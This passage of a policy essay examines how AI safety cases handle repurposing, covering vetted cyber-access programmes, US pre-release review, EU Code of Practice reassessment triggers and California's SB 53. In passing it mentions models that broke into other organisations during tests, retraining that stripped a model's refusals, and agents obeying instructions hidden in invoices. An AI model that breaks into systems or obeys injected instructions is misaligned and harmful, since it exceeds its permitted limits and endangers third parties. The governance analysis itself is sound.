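Glasswing admitted organisations that Anthropic had selected. OpenAI's Daybreak Access, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, also accepts applications from individuals, who must pass a government ID check and other identity checks. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the ordinary level of access.

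Organisations may have to describe their security work and the defensive tasks they want help with. OpenAI reviews each request and does not approve all of them. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. In security, a blue team is the defensive counterpart to a red team. Members' permissions depend on the access OpenAI has approved, and the main benefit is that the model refuses fewer security requests. Members turn this on for a single request in OpenAI's coding app. In the API, the standard safeguards apply unless the programmer includes the corresponding setting. This further narrows the range of uses assessed, because members can keep the standard safeguards for requests that don't need fewer refusals, such as planning a holiday.

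In October, Anthropic moved closer to this arrangement by opening three access tiers to qualifying security professionals (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers are named Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026), and all three include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, while Anthropic's public models continue to block most cyber tasks.

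These checks verify identity much better than intent. A physical passkey keeps out a thief who has only the password, and an ID check makes it harder for a banned user to return. Neither would stop a qualified security tester who decides to rob a client. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse and describes vetting as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

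A developer could test its vetting the way Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans. It could pay people to apply with invented employers and false purposes, then count how many get approved. If 15 out of 100 succeed, the developer shouldn't assume in its safety case that everyone with access is a genuine defender.

### The US government's early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Habtoor Research notes that the order states it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relies on no existing statute that would allow one and Congress had not passed a new one.

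The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. Ten days later, the export control order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the normal procedure but saw it as the best way to reach a wider release.

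*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) treats the two episodes as proof that the order had created a licensing system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the system de facto licensing. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for information about the framework.

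The argument persuasively describes the pressure on companies. A developer that releases a model without government approval now knows that officials may force it to withdraw the model days later. The difference still matters in law, because a company can refuse a request and can challenge an export control order in court, although few would want to lose their best product while waiting for a ruling.

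The secrecy is a bigger problem for a safety case than the label is. A nuclear plant operator knows what the regulator will ask it to show, but an AI developer can't write a top claim to meet a standard it hasn't seen. If officials share the standard only with the company, no one else can judge whether the model met it.

### Approved users find new uses too

Vetting doesn't stop people from repurposing a model. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This was a good result and still a kind of defence. But a hazard analysis of a tool that searches code for flaws would not have covered a tool that helps decide which payments to stop, where a false alarm could delay someone's house purchase.

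But the provider knows who the customer is and what the customer said it would do, so it can notice the payments, ask the bank about them, and extend its analysis or withdraw permission. With an anonymous user of a public model, it could do little more than block the requests. This argument is weaker when the new use looks like the approved one, as when a security tester attacks a company without its consent. For the riskiest work, a provider would need to see the tester's contract.

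The safety case also depends on the programme staying small. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident, through misuse or a leak. The provider should then expect one incident every 50 years with 200 organisations, but 20 a year with 200,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme of that size would have much the same problems as a public release, although the provider would have better records of who the users are.

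### Large companies get in first

Glasswing's launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, but no independent researchers who might want to test Anthropic's claims and no volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs.

Anthropic can answer that fixing software used by billions of people protects many who never apply for access, and that it could admit only a few organisations while it lacked strong safeguards. The June expansion added non-profits, and the October tiers let security teams apply. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans of open-source projects by its strongest models.

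A free scan gives maintainers a list of suspected flaws that they have to check themselves. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. For a volunteer with a few spare hours a week, the scan could be more of a burden than a benefit.

Researchers have a different complaint, because a scan doesn't let them study the model. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send a developer their analysis tools and receive the results without having a copy of the model. Mythos Preview did get some independent scrutiny from the UK institute AISI, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But a government institute is also a large and well-connected organisation, so this only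 partly answers the complaint.

### Who decides who gets in

Structured access lets a private company choose who can use an important technology. The company may favour its business partners, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners and also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that open release would spread power more fairly, because it lets everyone use a model as they like without giving anyone a say in how others use it. He compares open release to selling handcuffs, which mainly help the police even if many people can buy them, because the police have the legal authority to use them.

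His argument is a good reason not to assume that open release is democratic, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer. Government involvement alone doesn't solve the problem either. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy models like Mythos, but also objects to White House interventions without clear legal authority or concrete thresholds. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would address much of this objection. They would also help a safety case, because a reviewer could compare the people the provider admitted with those it said it would admit.

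### The lead runs out

Restricting access to one company's model helps only until other companies offer the same abilities more freely. In early June, Anthropic expected many competitors to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Supporters of structured access can accept this, because Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start. The objection then depends on how much the defenders repaired in the time available, and for open-source software the evidence is discouraging. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Between 8 October and 2 November, the number of possible flaws rose from just over 29,000 to almost 38,000, while the number that outside experts had reviewed rose from about 6,000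 to 6,376.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which is already generally available, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of Anthropic's security tools. A head start therefore helps an organisation with paid engineers much more than a volunteer project, and paying for reviewers and repairs may now do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

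The developer also has to decide what happens to its safety case when other models catch up. As with gpt-oss, the model may add almost no risk once attackers can get equal abilities elsewhere. That strengthens the argument for releasing it more widely, even though a hospital with unpatched software is in more danger than before.

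## The EU Code of Practice: reopening the assessment when use changes

With structured access, the developer mostly decides when a new use calls for a new analysis. The EU's AI Act limits this freedom by requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to keep assessing "systemic risks" throughout a model's life. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer must state in advance what would undermine its risk assessment, and redo the assessment if that happens.

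The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. This definition covers more than the 1,000-death events in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. For example, harm to the many ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning might count as an effect on public health.

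Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission has confirmed that developers can use the Code to show they comply with the Act, according to its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by the chapter's drafters Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, calls the central document a Model Report. It contains most of what a safety case does, including a justification, supporting evidence and a description of expected use.

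### What the developer writes before release

Suppose a developer offers a chat model through an API. An accounting-software company with 40,000 small-business clients uses it to summarise invoices, and staff at each business decide what to pay. A month later, the company uses the same, unchanged model to run an agent that reads a client's email and pays up to €5,000 a day in invoices without asking anyone.

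Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the developer to describe in its Model Report how people have used the model and how it expects them to use the model in future. Measure 7.3 requires it to explain its assumptions about how customers will build the model into other systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. Here, the developer assumes that a person reads every answer before any money is transferred.

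The developer can't choose that assumption just because it is convenient. The Code of Practice says in its introduction that an assessment should take account of the software that others may build the model into, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. After OpenClaw, which could already shop for its users, a developer could hardly call a payment agent unforeseeable.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for error and change. Suppose the developer estimates the yearly chance of a wave of fraud costing over €100 million at 1 in 10,000, and accepts up to 1 in 1,000. Its estimate assumes that people checking payments stop 98% of the fraudulent ones. Without those checks, 50 times as many get through. If the chance of a wave rises in proportion, it reaches 1 in 200, five times the limit.

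The developer need not use numbers like these, because the Code also allows ratings such as "moderate". With only a rating, a reviewer would find it hard to tell how much of the margin the payment agent had used up. The Code's examples of what a margin should cover include later gains in capability, tests that understate what the model can do, and ways around the safeguards. New uses are not among the examples, though the wording is broad enough to include them.

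The developer must also sort most risks into tiers defined by what the model can do. Other measures, such as risk estimates, are optional. This is a weakness when customers build agents, because a developer that looked only at capability tiers could conclude that giving an agent permission to make payments had changed nothing important.

Measure 7.2 is the most useful for dealing with repurposing because it requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A good entry would be "a customer lets the model make payments that nobody approves", since the developer can check for that. With an entry such as "use changes significantly", people would have to argue about what counts as significant after the change had happened. Buhl and colleagues recommended choosing triggers in advance, and companies that sign the Code commit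 to doing this.

### What reopens the assessment

Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor the model after release. The developer can choose from methods such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and code-sharing sites for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. It must monitor the model inside its own products, but the Code doesn't specify how closely the developer must watch what customers build. Anthropic's published studies of ordinary use also covered its own products more closely than what customers build.

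Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The examples of such grounds include:

- One of the conditions the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially, for instance through access to additional tools.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially.
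- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The payment agent fits at least the second and third descriptions, and the first if the developer wrote a good list. But the developer could argue that its justification still stands because the Code concerns only systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk requires that the harm can spread at scale through companies that build on a model. One client losing €5,000 is plainly not systemic, but if a criminal emails the same fraudulent invoice to all 40,000 clients, the losses could reach €200 million in a day. The case for an update is strong, but the developer is the first to judge whether its own product needs one.

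For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also give an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as at least as safe as one the developer has already shown to be safe.

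The first exception applies even if the model's use has changed. If millions of people started asking an unchanged chatbot for medical advice, the developer could skip the six-monthly update. It would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think the new use had undermined its justification, but without the regular review it might not discover those grounds. Once a developer has better models, its older ones also no longer need six-monthly updates, even if customers' agents still run on them.

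A model is exempt from the rules on systemic risk if the Commission accepts that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer has to make an inability argument, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for the exemption. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially.

### How long the old report stands

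The accounting company knows about the new use from the first day. The developer might notice it too, because requests to an agent usually include a description of the tools it can call, and one of those tools now makes payments. The developer would find this much harder if the customer had a zero-retention contract or reached the model through another company's cloud service. The AI Office learns of the new use only if the developer or somebody else tells it.

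Measure 10.1 reflects this limit by requiring the developer to document how others have built the model into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This is fair to a developer that can't see inside its customers' software, but it also means that a developer that looks less closely has less to document. A developer that deliberately avoided looking would probably be neglecting its duty to monitor.

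Once the developer learns of the change, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time". Suppose the agent starts making payments 30 days after the model's release, the developer notices on day 75, and it finishes the new assessment on day 120. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report, so the office may not see it until day 127. By then, the old report has been wrong for 97 days. If the developer discovers the change only during the six-monthly update on day 180, the old report has already been wrong for 150 days.

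The timing depends heavily on who made the change and whether it has already hurt anyone:

| Event | When the developer must act |
|---|---|
| It changes the model itself in a way that requires an update | Before the changed model is available |
| It learns that a customer's new use has undermined its justification | Within a reasonable amount of time |
| It confirms an update to the report | Within five business days |
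| The model contributes to serious harm to property or health | Initial report within 15 days |
| The model contributes to a death | Initial report within 10 days |
| The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Initial report within 5 days |
| The model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial report within 2 days |

The incident deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the Code allows for exceptional circumstances. The developer would probably have to finish the assessment before selling a payment agent of its own, but when a customer builds the same agent, the assessment comes afterwards.

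Under Measure 4.2, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards before carrying on. But it may not find this out until it finishes the reassessment, which has no fixed deadline. A developer that follows the Code could therefore take more than a month to decide whether its deployment is dangerous, whereas Clymer and colleagues gave their imaginary developer a month to correct a dangerous deployment.

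The open deadline is defensible because some assessments take much longer than others. Testing whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices might take a week, while a new study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory might take months. One compromise for changes of use would be to copy the Code's rules for incidents, which require a company to send a short initial report within days, update it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a full report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office would then learn early that a developer no longer trusted its own assessment.

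A developer could also shorten the first delay by contractually requiring customers to notify it before they let the model make payments. It could then start the assessment before the agent went live. Some customers would ignore the rule, but an accounting company with 40,000 clients has good reason to comply.

### When a customer takes over the duties

The accounting company changed the software around the model, so under the Commission's guidelines it is the provider of an AI system. The developer remains the provider of the model and keeps the duties of that role. The accounting company also has duties under the Act, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027.

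A company that changes the model itself can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission treats it as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

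Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. A customer that uses 1% of the original training compute reaches only about one thirty-third of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most companies that fine-tune a model won't become providers. The Commission wants companies to build on existing models without excessive paperwork, and a hotel chain that teaches a model its booking rules shouldn't have to report on biological weapons risks.

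Compute has the advantage that companies can estimate it fairly easily. Each training example takes more operations on a large model than on a small one, so a threshold relative to the original model's training compute adjusts for size. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, but it expects the number to grow.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The small retraining run that removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals could matter more to a safety case than a far larger run that taught a model Finnish. The Commission could depart from the threshold, because it calls the test indicative and promises to judge each case on its facts, but a company that has modified a model has little reason to volunteer for a case-by-case assessment.

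The threshold also leaves a gap between the original developer's analysis and the customer's duties. A customer that used 20% of the original compute would exceed the training buffer of a little over 10% in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, but would not become a provider. The original safety case would not cover the new model, and the customer would have no duty to write another. The original developer might have to update its report, but only if it learned what the customer had done.

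The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the systemic risk. That suggests the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss before release. The Code also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against hostile fine-tuning for the way the developer releases the model.

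If a customer doesn't know how much compute was used to train an advanced model and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the model actually took 10²⁶ operations, the customer would become a provider after doing a tenth of the training that would be needed if the developer had published the figure.

When customers fine-tune through an API, it isn't always clear who counts as having modified the model. The Commission names control over the weights as an important factor, which suggests it is the developer. It treats a developer's own later changes as part of the original model's lifecycle, so if the developer counts as the modifier, each customer's version would belong to the original model. The developer would then have to reassess any version that undermined its justification before the customer could use it.

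### Who has signed, and what the Commission has done

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. The list included none of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

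The Act still applies to providers that offer models in the EU without signing the Code. They have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information. But only signatories commit to the detailed triggers in Measure 7.6, and most developers whose models are easiest to repurpose haven't signed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38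 people.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the questions concerned copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview that the Commission also wanted to know how companies monitor the use of their models after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

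The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations during tests that summer. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The second question is close to asking whether the companies reopened their assessments when they should have.

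*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers a model under test. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act does apply to such a model, since they count a model's life from the start of its main training run. This uncertainty matters less for the payment agent, whose model is already on the market.

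An open letter that Uuk summarises urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This objection applies strongly to changes of use, because the developer decides what to monitor, whether a change is material and how long a reasonable update takes. The AI Office has a few dozen specialists, who can check some of those decisions but can't watch how thousands of customers use each model.

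The public can check even less. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and a signatory publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give a general description of the assessment's results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the assumptions about use or the conditions under which the justification would fail. A customer would need this omitted information most before building a payment agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* goes beyond this minimum by setting out the claims on which its argument about misalignment rests.

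### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and relies more on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk.

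The duty to publish a new report depends on changes to the model. If the accounting company lets an unchanged model make payments, the developer has released nothing new and doesn't have to publish another report. The developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a wave of fraudulent payments might not meet the law's definition of such an incident. Still, the accounting company could read the California report before building its agent and see whether the developer had intended the model for that use.
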